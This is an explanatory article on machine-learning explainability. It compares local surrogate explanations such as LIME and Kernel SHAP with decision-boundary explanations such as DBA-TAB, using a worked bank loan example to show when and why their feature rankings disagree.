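# When local surrogate explanations and decision-boundary explanations rank features differently, and how to tell which is faithful

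## Two ways to explain one prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "deny" or patients into likely and unlikely to have a disease. Most classifiers learn their rule from past cases, and the rule is often too complicated to read. People who have to justify a single prediction therefore use explanation methods, which give each feature of the case (income, age, blood pressure) a number showing how much it mattered. Different methods can give different numbers, rankings and even opposite signs for the same prediction by the same classifier.

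A local surrogate explanation is a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, fitted to the classifier's outputs on samples tied to the case. LIME and Kernel SHAP are the best-known methods of this kind. A boundary explanation derives feature importance from the direction the decision boundary faces at the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. DBA-TAB does this for tabular data. In one heart disease case, the two approaches led to opposite conclusions about the same patient. It is not obvious what to do about such a disagreement, or whether either explanation is wrong.

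### Score, decision and boundary

Take a bank that judges applicants on two features, income and savings. Both count from zero, and one unit of each is one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread among past applicants. The bank's classifier first computes a score:

f = 2 × income + savings − 4.2

This score is the log-odds of repayment, the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying. The bank turns the score into a decision with a threshold of zero, which corresponds to a repayment probability of one half. It approves everyone with a positive score and denies the rest. The decision discards much of the information in the score, since applicants at −0.1 and −5 are both denied.

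The explained point, x0, is an applicant with income 1 and savings 0.2. The score is −2, the probability of repayment is about 12%, and the decision is a denial. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, which for this formula is a straight line. Its normal vector, the direction at right angles to it, is (2, 1), or two steps of income for each step of savings. The shortest route from x0 to the line runs in that direction and ends at the nearest boundary point, xb, which has income 1.8 and savings 0.6 and lies 0.89 units from x0.

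### Agreement on a straight line, conflict on a curve

The bank's score is already a weighted sum, so a surrogate fitted to it without any penalty on the size of its weights recovers the slopes exactly, 2 for income and 1 for savings. The normal vector has the same two numbers. At any point, the gradient (the list of the score's slopes for each feature) is at right angles to the line of equal score through that point, because the score does not change along the line. The boundary is one such line. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient at x0 and the normal vector at xb point in the same direction. Using the probability instead of the log-odds changes only the gradient's length. At x0 the slopes become roughly 0.21 and 0.105, which is still two to one.

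Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, start from the same case, a linear classifier. They note that several gradient-based explanation methods return the boundary's normal vector, up to scaling and a constant shift. They call this vector the only faithful explanation of a linear classification because other directions may raise the score without describing how the classifier divides the inputs. In doing so, they already assume that the division is what should be explained.

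Suppose the bank switches to a curved classifier:

f = income + savings² − 2.4

Savings now count for little when they are small and for a lot when they are large. The same applicant scores −1.36 and is denied again. At x0 the slopes are 1 for income and 0.4 for savings, since the slope of a square is twice the value. The boundary is a curve, and its nearest point to the applicant has income 1.4 and savings 1.0. The slopes at that point are 1 for income and 2 for savings, and they give the normal vector. A surrogate fitted tightly around the applicant therefore gives income 2.5 times the weight of savings, while the boundary explanation gives savings twice the weight of income.

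Both calculations are correct. A small increase in income raises this applicant's score more than an equal increase in savings, but the smallest change that would lead to approval is mostly in savings (0.8 units, against 0.4 units of income).

What lets the two part is curvature, and more exactly the turn of the gradient between x0 and xb. A bend in the score is not enough by itself. Turning log-odds into probabilities bends the score of the linear classifier, but its lines of equal score stay straight and parallel. Wang and colleagues put a ceiling on the gap. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x0, then

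‖n − g(x0)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x0 − xb‖

where g(x0) is the gradient at the explained point and n is the normal vector, given the length of the gradient at xb. For the curved classifier λ is 2 and the distance 0.89, so the ceiling is 1.79; the actual gap is 1.6. A low ceiling guarantees that the two vectors are close. A high one proves nothing, because the vectors may agree anyway. In the same authors' measurements on networks that classify ImageNet photographs, the gap was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained to keep its predictions steady under small changes to the image. Those are distances between vectors, and a ranking can survive a large one or flip over a small one.

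### What a feature's importance can mean

In the bank example, a feature's importance has meant its weight, which is the change in the score per unit of change in the feature. Many methods, including Kernel SHAP, instead report a contribution, which is how much of the difference between this case's score and a reference case's score the feature accounts for. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that every method that splits a prediction into contributions needs a reference, whether or not its user states one. Common choices are a case with all features at zero, the population average, or a draw from the training data.

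For a linear classifier, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and a reference value. Suppose the reference is the average applicant, who has income 1.2 and savings 1.2 and scores −0.6. The denied applicant scores 1.4 less. Income accounts for 0.4 of that and savings for 1.0, so savings rank first, although their weight is half that of income. If the reference is instead an approved applicant with income 2 and savings 0.5, income accounts for 2.0 of the difference and savings for 0.3, so income ranks first, as it does by weight.

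Two analysts can rank the features of a linear classifier in opposite order because one reports weights and the other reports contributions, or because they chose different reference points. The surrogate's slope and the boundary's normal vector agree when both are expressed as weights in the same units, so the two explanations have to be put in that form before anyone compares them.

### The disagreement problem

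A ranking reversal occurs when two explanations of one prediction put the same two features in opposite order of importance, measured by absolute value, as happened with the bank's curved classifier. A sign reversal occurs when raising a feature pushes the prediction towards one class according to one explanation and towards the opposite class according to the other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a case described by a data scientist, in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

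That study gave the problem its name. The researchers interviewed a small sample of 25 data scientists at three American companies, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement between methods. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Four use only the top few features of each explanation: the share that appear in both lists, and the shares that also match in rank, in sign, or in both rank and sign. The fifth is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. The sixth is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations, so (ties aside) the remainder is the share of ranking reversals.

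Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using data on 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features), 1,000 German loan applicants (with twenty features), news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in multiple cases. But on photographs, where LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored the same image segments, their rank correlation was about 0.90.

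In the tabular results, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at points around the case. Gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was weak. This pattern fits the difference between weights and contributions, because the first pair reports slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the feature's value or by its distance from a reference. Some of the measured disagreement therefore probably comes from different definitions of "importance". None of the six methods searches for the nearest decision boundary, so the study doesn't measure how often surrogate and boundary explanations conflict.

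*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) found a related conflict, again using the German loan data. It compared LIME and two versions of SHAP with rules extracted from the same random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees), and the attributions and rules conflicted in places. The authors judged agreement by eye, so their results can't be compared numerically with the 2022 figures. Researchers have also made some progress on the causes. *GRANITE* (2026) takes up a 2025 diagnosis that traces much of the disagreement to how methods treat features that act jointly and features that are correlated.

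### Faithful to what?

In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants had met such conflicts between explanations at work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb to settle them, five had no clear method, and two said they would measure how faithful each explanation is. Measuring faithfulness is the right approach, but it requires specifying what the explanation should be faithful to.

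The usual definitions of faithfulness don't distinguish between a model's score and its decision boundary. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, define faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation's importances correlate with the model's actual behaviour. One of their two measures changes features and records how far the prediction moves, so it tests the explanation against the score. Yet they describe its highest value as complete alignment with the model's decision boundary. This mistake would do little harm for a linear classifier, but the bank's classifier is curved. Weights of 1 and 0.4 accurately describe its score around the applicant, but the accurate weights for the nearest boundary are 1 and 2.

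An explanation is faithful when it accurately describes the classifier's behaviour with respect to the target its user has stated, either the score around x0 or the decision boundary near x0. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) finds that surrogate methods also leave their target unstated. They share the aim of explaining a prediction "locally" but sample from quite different regions. In the paper's example of a refused loan, the customer may want to know what separates them from similar customers whom the bank accepted, while a regulator may be looking for signs of discrimination.

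Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods differ, asking which is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. That is fair until someone specifies what the explanation should capture, after which a calculation can show that an explanation is wrong.

This suggests an order of work for anyone holding two rankings that conflict. Compute both explanations for the same classifier, in the same units and with the same meaning of importance. The classifier must really be the same one: across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports, 76.8% of pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features. Next, check the settings, by repeating the calculation with fresh random samples, other neighbourhood sizes and other encodings of the features. Numbers can move here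 without the order moving. When Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorted applicants' or patients' ages

 into bins while holding the classifier fixed, Kernel SHAP's figure for age shifted by more than its own noise in all six test conditions, yet the rankings barely changed (median rank correlation above 0.979).

If the reversal remains after those checks, the analyst should look for its cause, such as a gradient that changes direction between x0 and xb. The analyst should then choose the target based on what the explanation's reader needs to know, and test each explanation against that target.

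## Computing a local surrogate explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works without access to the classifier's internals. It only sends inputs to the classifier and reads the scores that come back. For a table of data the procedure has five steps:

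1. Draw a few thousand artificial cases, called samples, by varying the features at random.
2. Run the classifier on every sample z and record its score f(z).
3. Give each sample the weight exp(−D(x0, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the explained point and σ is the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model g to the scores, counting errors on heavily weighted samples for more.
5. Read the coefficients of g as the explanation.

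Steps 3 and 4 amount to finding the g that minimises

Σ exp(−D(x0, z)²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the samples and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. In the original paper the penalty is a hard limit: g may use at most K features. A sample at distance σ gets 37% of the weight of a sample at x0, and one at distance 2σ gets less than 2%.

The documentation of the LIME software gives a default of 5,000 samples and a kernel width of σ = 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. The width scales with √d because typical distances between cases grow at that rate as features are added. But in *lime tabular*, a hosted copy of an older version of the source code, the weight is the square root of the published expression, which is equivalent to making σ 1.41 times wider. Some research papers also misstate the default as √(0.75d), and others as 0.75. For 20 features, the documented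 default is 3.35, while the misstated versions give 3.87 and 0.75, so a reported kernel width is hard to interpret without its formula.

### Where the samples fall

The usual picture of LIME shows samples scattered closely around the case. The tabular software does something else by default. It draws each feature from the spread of the whole training set, and x0 enters mainly through the weights. (It also sorts features into bins by default. The calculation here leaves the bins out.)

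In the bank's example, the curved classifier is f = income + savings² − 2.4, the denied applicant has savings of 0.2, and the average applicant has 1.2. The software draws savings from a bell curve around 1.2. Multiplying that curve by the software's weights produces a second bell curve. With two features and the default width, its centre is 53% of the way from the applicant to the average, at savings of 0.73. Because the weighted samples form a bell curve, the fitted coefficient equals the score's average slope across them, here 2 × 0.73 = 1.46. The surrogate therefore reports 1.46 for savings and 1 for income, which reverses the ranking given by the true slopes at the applicant, 0.4 and 1. Its order matches the boundary explanation's, but only because the average applicant happens to have more savings.

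This gets worse with more features, because σ² grows with the number of features while the samples' spread in each feature stays the same. The same calculation puts the centre 85% of the way to the average with ten features and 92% with twenty. An analyst can spot the problem by explaining two very different cases. If the coefficients hardly change, the surrogate mostly describes the average case.

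The software's sample_around_instance option centres the samples on x0. In the hosted source code, it keeps the training set's standard deviation and has no effect while binning is on. For the bank's classifier, moving the centre is enough, because savings then get a coefficient of 0.4 at any width (the steeper slope on one side cancels the shallower slope on the other). A score that levels off or changes direction within one standard deviation would also need a narrower spread. The online textbook chapter *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* reports that Laugel and colleagues (2018) preferred this kind of local sampling to weighting distant samples afterwards.

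Wide sampling can still be useful because it covers the range where the classifier had data to learn from and picks up effects in tree-based models, whose scores move in jumps and are flat in between. But it can produce unrealistic samples, because LIME draws every feature independently. If income and savings rise together in the training data, many samples will combine a high value of one with a low value of the other, and the surrogate will partly describe the classifier's behaviour on these unrealistic combinations.

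### Kernel width and its failure at zero

A smaller σ gives distant samples less weight, but making it too small can reduce every coefficient to zero. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found this at σ = 0.1 when they used LIME without binning to explain a random forest trained on a standard dataset of wines. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

This happens because LIME draws its samples before applying the kernel, so narrowing the kernel only reduces the weight of samples away from x0. Eventually x0 is almost the only sample with any weight, and a single point does not determine a slope. The software's penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression) then shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. In the bank example with σ = 0.1, the 5,000 samples together have about as much weight as 30 samples at x0 would. With a ridge penalty of 1, the coefficients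 are about 0.23 for income and 0.10 for savings, instead of roughly 1 and 0.4. At σ = 0.01, both are practically zero. With more features, this shrinkage starts at a larger kernel width, because fewer samples land near x0.

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, uses σ when it draws samples. (The "s" stands for "smoothed"; Stabilized-LIME, a 2021 method, has the same abbreviation.) For tabular data, it draws every sample from a normal distribution centred on x0 with standard deviation σ and weights them equally. If the score is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient at x0 as σ shrinks.

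On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, s-LIME's surrogate reproduced 79% of the variation in a small neural network's scores, compared with 31% for LIME. Some of that gain is automatic, since any smooth function is nearly linear in a small enough neighbourhood. A better test is whether the explanation includes the features that a model is known to use. For a logistic regression on the same data, s-LIME recovered all of these features, compared with an average of 52% for LIME.

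The remedy does not help with decision trees and random forests. Their scores are constant almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and a very local s-LIME explanation is zero too. That explanation is accurate but uninformative, so the analyst has to widen σ until the samples cross some of the jumps in the score. The best width also varies from case to case. For three inputs to the same deep time-series classifier, the widths that gave the best fit were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

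If s-LIME is fitted with ridge regression, the coefficients still partly collapse toward zero, because 5,000 samples with σ = 0.01 vary too little to outweigh a penalty of 1. Ordinary least squares avoids this, as does dividing the samples' offsets from x0 by σ before the fit and converting the coefficients back afterwards.

If the width is too small, the coefficients vanish or vary widely between random seeds. If it is too large, the surrogate fits poorly or its coefficients barely differ from case to case.

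### Binning

By default, the tabular software divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. For savings, the surrogate's only input is whether a sample falls in the same bin as the applicant. The main argument for binning is that it makes the output easy to read, as in "savings below 0.5 count against approval".

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the limits of these coefficients as the number of samples grows. With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is the average score of samples in x0's bin minus the average score of samples in the other bins, which makes it a contribution rather than a slope. For a linear classifier, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value in x0's bin and its average value across the other bins. As with other contributions, ranking features by these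 coefficients can give a different order from ranking them by weight.

Their formulas have several consequences. Features that the classifier ignores get a coefficient of zero, as they should. All cases in the same combination of bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, but two nearly identical cases on either side of a bin's edge can get quite different ones. An important feature can also get a coefficient close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a ten-feature linear model at a point x0 near the middle of the data, first with four bins per feature and then with five. With five bins, all the coefficients were close to zero, because x0 sat in a central bin and the effects of the bins on either side cancelled out. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their earlier study of a simplified LIME, had already shown that changing one parameter could remove important features from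 the explanation.

Binning doesn't protect against a bad kernel width. As the width goes to zero, all the coefficients again go to zero, and a coefficient can change sign on the way. This happened when Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regression on wine data. LIME can therefore give the same feature opposite signs at two different widths. They advise using a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory.

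The apparent conflict with the s-LIME result arises because the two papers use LIME for different purposes. With a wide kernel, binned LIME gives a stable explanation that compares x0's bins with the rest of the data. To describe the score's slope at x0, and especially to compare it with the direction of a decision boundary, an analyst needs to drop the bins and should fit the surrogate to samples drawn tightly around x0. An analyst who must keep the bins should at least repeat the explanation with a different number of them and check whether any features disappear from it.

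### Probabilities, log-odds and the number of features

LIME's classification mode is designed for probabilities, and the hosted code prints a warning if the class outputs don't add up to one. An analyst who wants to explain log-odds can use the regression mode.

Most readers of an explanation understand probabilities, and because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, a few extreme samples can't dominate the fit. But probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Under the bank's linear classifier, an applicant with a log-odds score of −5 has a repayment probability of 0.7%, and the slope for income at that point is only about 1.3 percentage points per unit. A surrogate fitted close to that applicant returns tiny coefficients for every feature. Log-odds avoid the flattening, but they are infinite when a model outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, as random forests sometimes do, and very large values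 can dominate a squared-error fit.

The choice between fitting log-odds and fitting probabilities matters more when the samples are spread widely. A probability changes fastest with the log-odds when it is near one half, so a wide fit to probabilities gives extra influence to samples near the decision boundary. In the bank's curved example, switching the wide default fit from log-odds to probabilities changes the ratio of the savings coefficient to the income coefficient from 1.46 to roughly 1.4. This shift is small, but it could be larger for other classifiers.

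The penalty Ω(g) limits the number of weights in the explanation, because a list of several hundred is too long to read. Ribeiro and colleagues select K features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the selected features. The current software keeps at most ten features by default. If the limit is above six, the automatic setting selects features by the size of the coefficient times the feature's value, so a feature with a large coefficient can be dropped because its value is near zero. When two features carry much the same information, a sparse fit may keep either one. If the selected features change between random seeds or whenever K changes, that is a sign that the limit is too strict. For a comparison with a boundary explanation, which assigns a number to every feature, it is best to turn selection off and shorten the list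 only when presenting it.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the same regression machinery and gave it a different purpose. Their method, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the score at x0 and an average score over some background data. The Shapley value of feature i is

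φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset S of the features other than i. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep their values from x0 and the rest take values from the background data. If we switch the features from background values to x0's values one at a time, the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the change in v when feature i switches, averaged over all orders.

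Twenty features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP gets around this by sampling subsets and fitting a linear model whose inputs record which features are switched on. Each subset with s features on gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With four features, subsets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and pairs get 0.125. The empty and full subsets would get infinite weight, which in practice means that the contributions must add up exactly to the difference being explained. Lundberg and Lee proved that a least-squares fit with these weights and no complexity penalty returns the Shapley values.

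Under the curved classifier, the denied applicant scores −1.36 and the average applicant scores 0.24. With the average applicant as the background, income contributes −0.2 to the difference of −1.6 and savings contribute −1.4. With the full set of past applicants as the background, income still contributes −0.2, but the savings contribution changes by about 70%, to −2.4, because the average of savings² (2.44) is larger than the square of average savings (1.44).

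The background data thus serve as the reference point that any contribution-based method needs. A broad sample of past cases helps explain why this applicant scored lower than most, while a sample of approved applicants helps explain how this applicant differs from people who got the loan. If drawing a new sample of background rows changes the feature ranking, the sample is too small. Kernel SHAP also usually fills in the switched-off features as if they were independent of the others, so it queries the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values, as LIME does.

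Kernel SHAP weights a sample by how many features are switched on, not by how far it lies from x0, so a sample with savings of 3 counts as much as one with savings of 0.3 if both have the same number of features switched on. "Local" therefore means something different for each method. LIME without bins estimates how fast the score changes around x0, while Kernel SHAP divides the difference in score between x0 and the background among the features. Gaudel and colleagues call the two methods complementary rather than competing, which seems right.

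Dividing a feature's contribution by how far the feature moved from its background value gives a contribution per unit. For the denied applicant, with the average applicant as background, this is 1 for income and 1.4 for savings. But 1.4 is the average slope of the score between savings of 1.2 and 0.2, not the slope at 0.2. The result also becomes unstable when a feature's value is close to its background value. Kernel SHAP is therefore a poor way to estimate the gradient at x0.

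### MAPLE and neural decision trees

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduced MAPLE, which has no kernel width. MAPLE trains a random forest to imitate the classifier's scores on the training data. It then weights each training case by how often it ends up in the same leaf (final group) of a tree as x0, with more weight when few other cases share that leaf. It ranks the features by how much they help at the first split of each tree, keeps the best ones, and fits a weighted linear model to the real training cases. The neighbourhood is narrow where the score changes quickly and wide where it is flat. Plumb and colleagues used MAPLE and LIME to explain support vector regressions on eight datasets, and measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output at nearby points. With a spread of 0.1 standard deviations around each case,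 MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven datasets, and the difference on the eighth was not statistically significant. At 0.25, LIME was significantly better on the three datasets with the most features. Plumb and colleagues reasonably regard that spread as too large to count as local in so many dimensions, but the result also shows that which method is more accurate can depend on how large a neighbourhood the tester picks.

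More recent methods replace the linear model. LIMEtree (2025) uses trees to explain several classes together. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) proposes NDT-LIME, which first fits an ordinary decision tree to LIME's weighted samples. It then converts the tree into a small neural network, replacing each yes-or-no split with a smooth transition, and tunes the network to match the classifier's scores more closely.

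Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested NDT-LIME on eight tabular datasets, using it to explain a four-layer neural network. They measured R², the share of variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Linear LIME scored below 0.56 on six of the eight datasets, so a linear fit missed much of the network's behaviour in the neighbourhoods tested. NDT-LIME scored higher than linear LIME on seven. On California house prices it scored 0.96 against linear LIME's 0.30, but on house prices in Ames, Iowa, it scored 0.71 against 0.87. Its explanations also varied more between runs on most of the datasets. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for linear LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may help uncover better explanations, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a ranking reversal is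 real.

The higher R² also measures only how well the surrogate's predictions fit the model's. A neural decision tree has no single set of coefficients, so ranking features requires a further step, such as taking the surrogate's gradient at x0, and R² doesn't measure the accuracy of that step. The paper repeatedly describes the goal as capturing the local decision boundary, but NDT-LIME minimises the gap between the surrogate's scores and the model's, so it still explains the score rather than the boundary.

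## Computing an explanation from the decision boundary

To describe the decision boundary instead of the score, an analyst has to sample near the boundary. Most methods do this in three steps:

1. Find xb, the nearest boundary point.
2. Generate cases around xb, on both sides of the boundary, and record the class that the classifier gives each one.
3. Fit a linear classifier to those classes. Its coefficients approximate the normal vector at xb.

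The fit uses only the predicted classes, so the procedure also works on a classifier that outputs no probabilities, such as a support vector machine. To run LIME on such a classifier, an analyst first has to convert its outputs into probabilities, which can shift the boundary slightly.

The bank's curved classifier, f = income + savings² − 2.4, is a useful test case because the answer is known. For the denied applicant (income 1, savings 0.2), the search should find the boundary point at income 1.4 and savings 1.0, and the fit should give income and savings coefficients in the ratio 1 to 2.

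### Finding the nearest boundary point

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) introduced LocalSurrogate. Its first step uses Growing Spheres, a search algorithm from the same group's *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017). Growing Spheres generates random points around x0 in every direction and increases the radius until the classifier assigns one of them a different class from x0. It needs no training data or access to the classifier's internals.

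This search works well with two features but badly with twenty. Suppose the boundary is flat and the search samples random points on a sphere whose radius is 10% larger than the distance to the boundary. With two features, one point in seven lies past the boundary, compared with about one in 170 million with twenty. With twenty features, a search that tries 1,000 points per sphere would typically not find a crossing until the radius was about 1.6 times the true distance. If the boundary is curved, the crossing it found could be on quite a different part of the boundary from the nearest point.

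Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, search along a few lines instead of in all directions. Their method for tabular data, DBA-TAB, draws a straight line from x0 to each of the k closest training cases of the opposite class. The two ends of each line have different classes, so the boundary must cross it somewhere. DBA-TAB finds the crossing by bisection, which means it classifies the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still differ in class, and repeats. Twenty rounds locate the crossing to within a millionth of the line's length. The crossing closest to x0 becomes xb. With k = 1,000, this takes about 20,000 queries, regardless of the number of features.

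Bisection can go wrong in two ways. First, both ends of a line may be on the same side of the boundary, so the classifier must assign the training cases to the opposite class from x0, whatever their recorded labels. Second, a line may cross the boundary three times, and bisection can then return the crossing farthest from x0. Classifying a few points between x0 and the returned crossing usually reveals this second problem.

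The lines also go only where there are training cases. The table shows where DBA-TAB would place the crossing for three approved applicants in the bank's records.

| Approved applicant (income, savings) | Crossing (income, savings) | Distance from x0 | Slope for savings (income = 1) | Angle between the line and the normal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.2 | 1.66, 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.72 | 15° |
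| 2.0, 0.7 | 1.95, 0.67 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 27° |
| 2.6, 0.3 | 2.32, 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 26° |
| (true nearest point) | 1.40, 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0° |

With k = 1, the search would use only the applicant closest to x0, who has savings of 0.7, and would miss the shorter route to the boundary, towards the applicant with savings of 1.2. If the bank had approved only people with high incomes and small savings, xb would be at income 2.32, and income would rank first. A search that misses the nearest boundary point can therefore reverse the ranking by itself. Vlassopoulos and colleagues set k to 500 or 1,000, which in a small dataset covers every case of the opposite class.

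The last column of the table can show that a search has missed the nearest boundary point, xb. The shortest route from x0 to a smooth boundary meets it at right angles, so at the true xb the displacement from x0 and the normal vector point in the same direction. A large angle between them means that a nearer point exists. A small angle is weaker evidence that the point is xb, since it also occurs at a point that is nearest only among its immediate neighbours. If the angle is large, the analyst can start again from x0, move along the normal vector, and bisect along that line. For the crossing at 1.66 and 0.86, doing this once reduces the distance to 0.896 and raises the slope for savings to 1.95.

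If a search misses the nearest point on the boundary, how much that matters depends partly on what the analyst wants to claim. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes strong from weak counterfactuals, where a counterfactual is a changed version of the case that gets a different class. A strong counterfactual is the closest such version, so no smaller change would alter the decision. A weak one is any nearby version with a different class, so a smaller change might also alter the decision. Practical algorithms search locally and return weak counterfactuals, so the distance they report is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

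Searches on neural networks usually use adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for a small change to an input that alters its class. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the exact nearest piece of boundary is NP-hard for networks built from linear pieces, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They run three different attacks within a time limit and keep the closest result. Trying several methods this way is good practice for any search with a random or approximate element.

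### Sampling around xb and fitting the classifier

LocalSurrogate draws samples uniformly from a ball around xb and trains the surrogate on the classes that the classifier assigns them. The user must choose the ball's radius, which determines how much of the boundary the surrogate describes. The radius is 0.3 in Laugel and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration.

DBA-TAB chooses its radius automatically, and its samples have an unusual shape. For each feature j it creates two points, one with the feature raised and one with it lowered:

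v(j, +) = xb + α eⱼ  and  v(j, −) = xb − α eⱼ,  where α = r × ‖xb − x0‖

Here eⱼ is a step of one unit in feature j alone, and r is a number still to be chosen. With d features this gives 2d points. Each of the m samples is a weighted average of all of them, with random weights that are never negative and always add up to one. Written out for one feature, this is

xⱼ = xb,ⱼ + α × (w(j, +) − w(j, −))

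where w(j, +) and w(j, −) are the weights on the raised and lowered points. When the two weights are similar they cancel, so most features in a sample barely move and a few move further.

The samples typically lie well within a distance α of xb. The weights must add up to one, so each gets smaller as features are added, and the typical distance of a sample from xb is α/√(2d + 1), which is 0.45α with two features and 0.16α with twenty. The same value of r therefore means different things in tables with different numbers of features, and a reader can't compare it directly with the radius of LocalSurrogate's ball.

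Vlassopoulos and colleagues reject the ball because the number of samples needed to cover it densely grows exponentially with d. A linear fit needs far fewer samples, only enough to estimate d coefficients and an intercept. The search for xb in all directions seems to be the more serious obstacle for LocalSurrogate in large tables.

DBA-TAB then fits a logistic regression without a penalty, which avoids the shrinkage that distorts LIME's coefficients at small kernel widths. But if a flat surface separates the two classes of samples perfectly, the regression has no finite solution, and its coefficients grow until the software stops. The ratios between the coefficients are still informative, but the analyst should scale the vector to length one before reporting it because its overall size is not meaningful.

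To choose r, DBA-TAB repeats the sampling and fitting for a grid of values, typically from 0.1 to 10. Each value gives a coefficient vector β. For each one, the method starts at x0, goes in the direction of β towards the opposite class, and finds the distance to the boundary by bisecting the line between x0 and

x′ = x0 − y0 × γ × β/‖β‖,  with γ = ‖x0 − xb‖ + 0.1

where y0 is the class of x0, written as +1 or −1. It keeps the r that gives the shortest distance. A direction that has not reached the boundary by x′ is worse than the route to xb, so the method loses nothing by stopping there. The tuning can also partly correct a poor xb, since the fitted direction may lead to a nearer crossing. However, it optimises the same quantity that the boundary-distance test measures, which gives DBA-TAB an advantage over other methods in that test.

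This approach assumes that straight-line distance is sensible for the data. DBA-TAB therefore requires standardised and decorrelated features. A different version for images searches in a learned, compressed representation.

### LEAFAGE: using only real cases

In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) objected that a ball of fixed radius can be too small to include both classes or too large for a linear fit. Their method uses the training data to determine the size instead. It finds the closest training case the classifier puts in the opposite class and treats that case as the boundary point. It then collects the i × d training cases of each class nearest to that point, where i is a small whole number (10 in their experiments), and fits a linear classifier to the classes the model predicts for them.

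LEAFAGE generates no artificial cases, so it never relies on how the classifier treats combinations of features that don't occur. It also guarantees that both classes appear in equal numbers. However, using only existing cases limits how precisely it can locate the boundary. For the bank's applicant, the neighbourhood would be centred on the approved applicant with income 2.0 and savings 0.7, who is already past the boundary and 0.7 units from the true xb. In a small dataset, the neighbourhood can include nearly every case. With 11 features and i = 10, LEAFAGE needs 220 cases, which would be most of a training set of 242 patients. An analyst can check for this by dividing the number of cases LEAFAGE uses by the size of the training set.

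### ABLE: pairs that bracket the boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, find many boundary points instead of one. ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) begins with n neighbours of x0, which it makes by adding random noise z from a standard normal distribution and shortening it to fit within a radius r:

xᵢ = x0 + zᵢ × min(1, r/‖zᵢ‖)

Khadka and colleagues settled on r = 0.2 and n = 150. Nearly every zᵢ is longer than 0.2, so nearly all the neighbours end up exactly 0.2 from x0.

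For each neighbour, ABLE runs an adversarial attack until the class changes, then a second attack from the new point back to the original class. The two resulting points form a pair close to the boundary, with one point on each side. A logistic regression on all the pairs gives the coefficients. If the attacks found the smallest possible changes, the pairs for the bank's applicant would cover about half a unit of boundary, with xb in the middle. With more than two classes, the second attack has to aim at the original class, because an attack that accepts any change of class might end in a third one.

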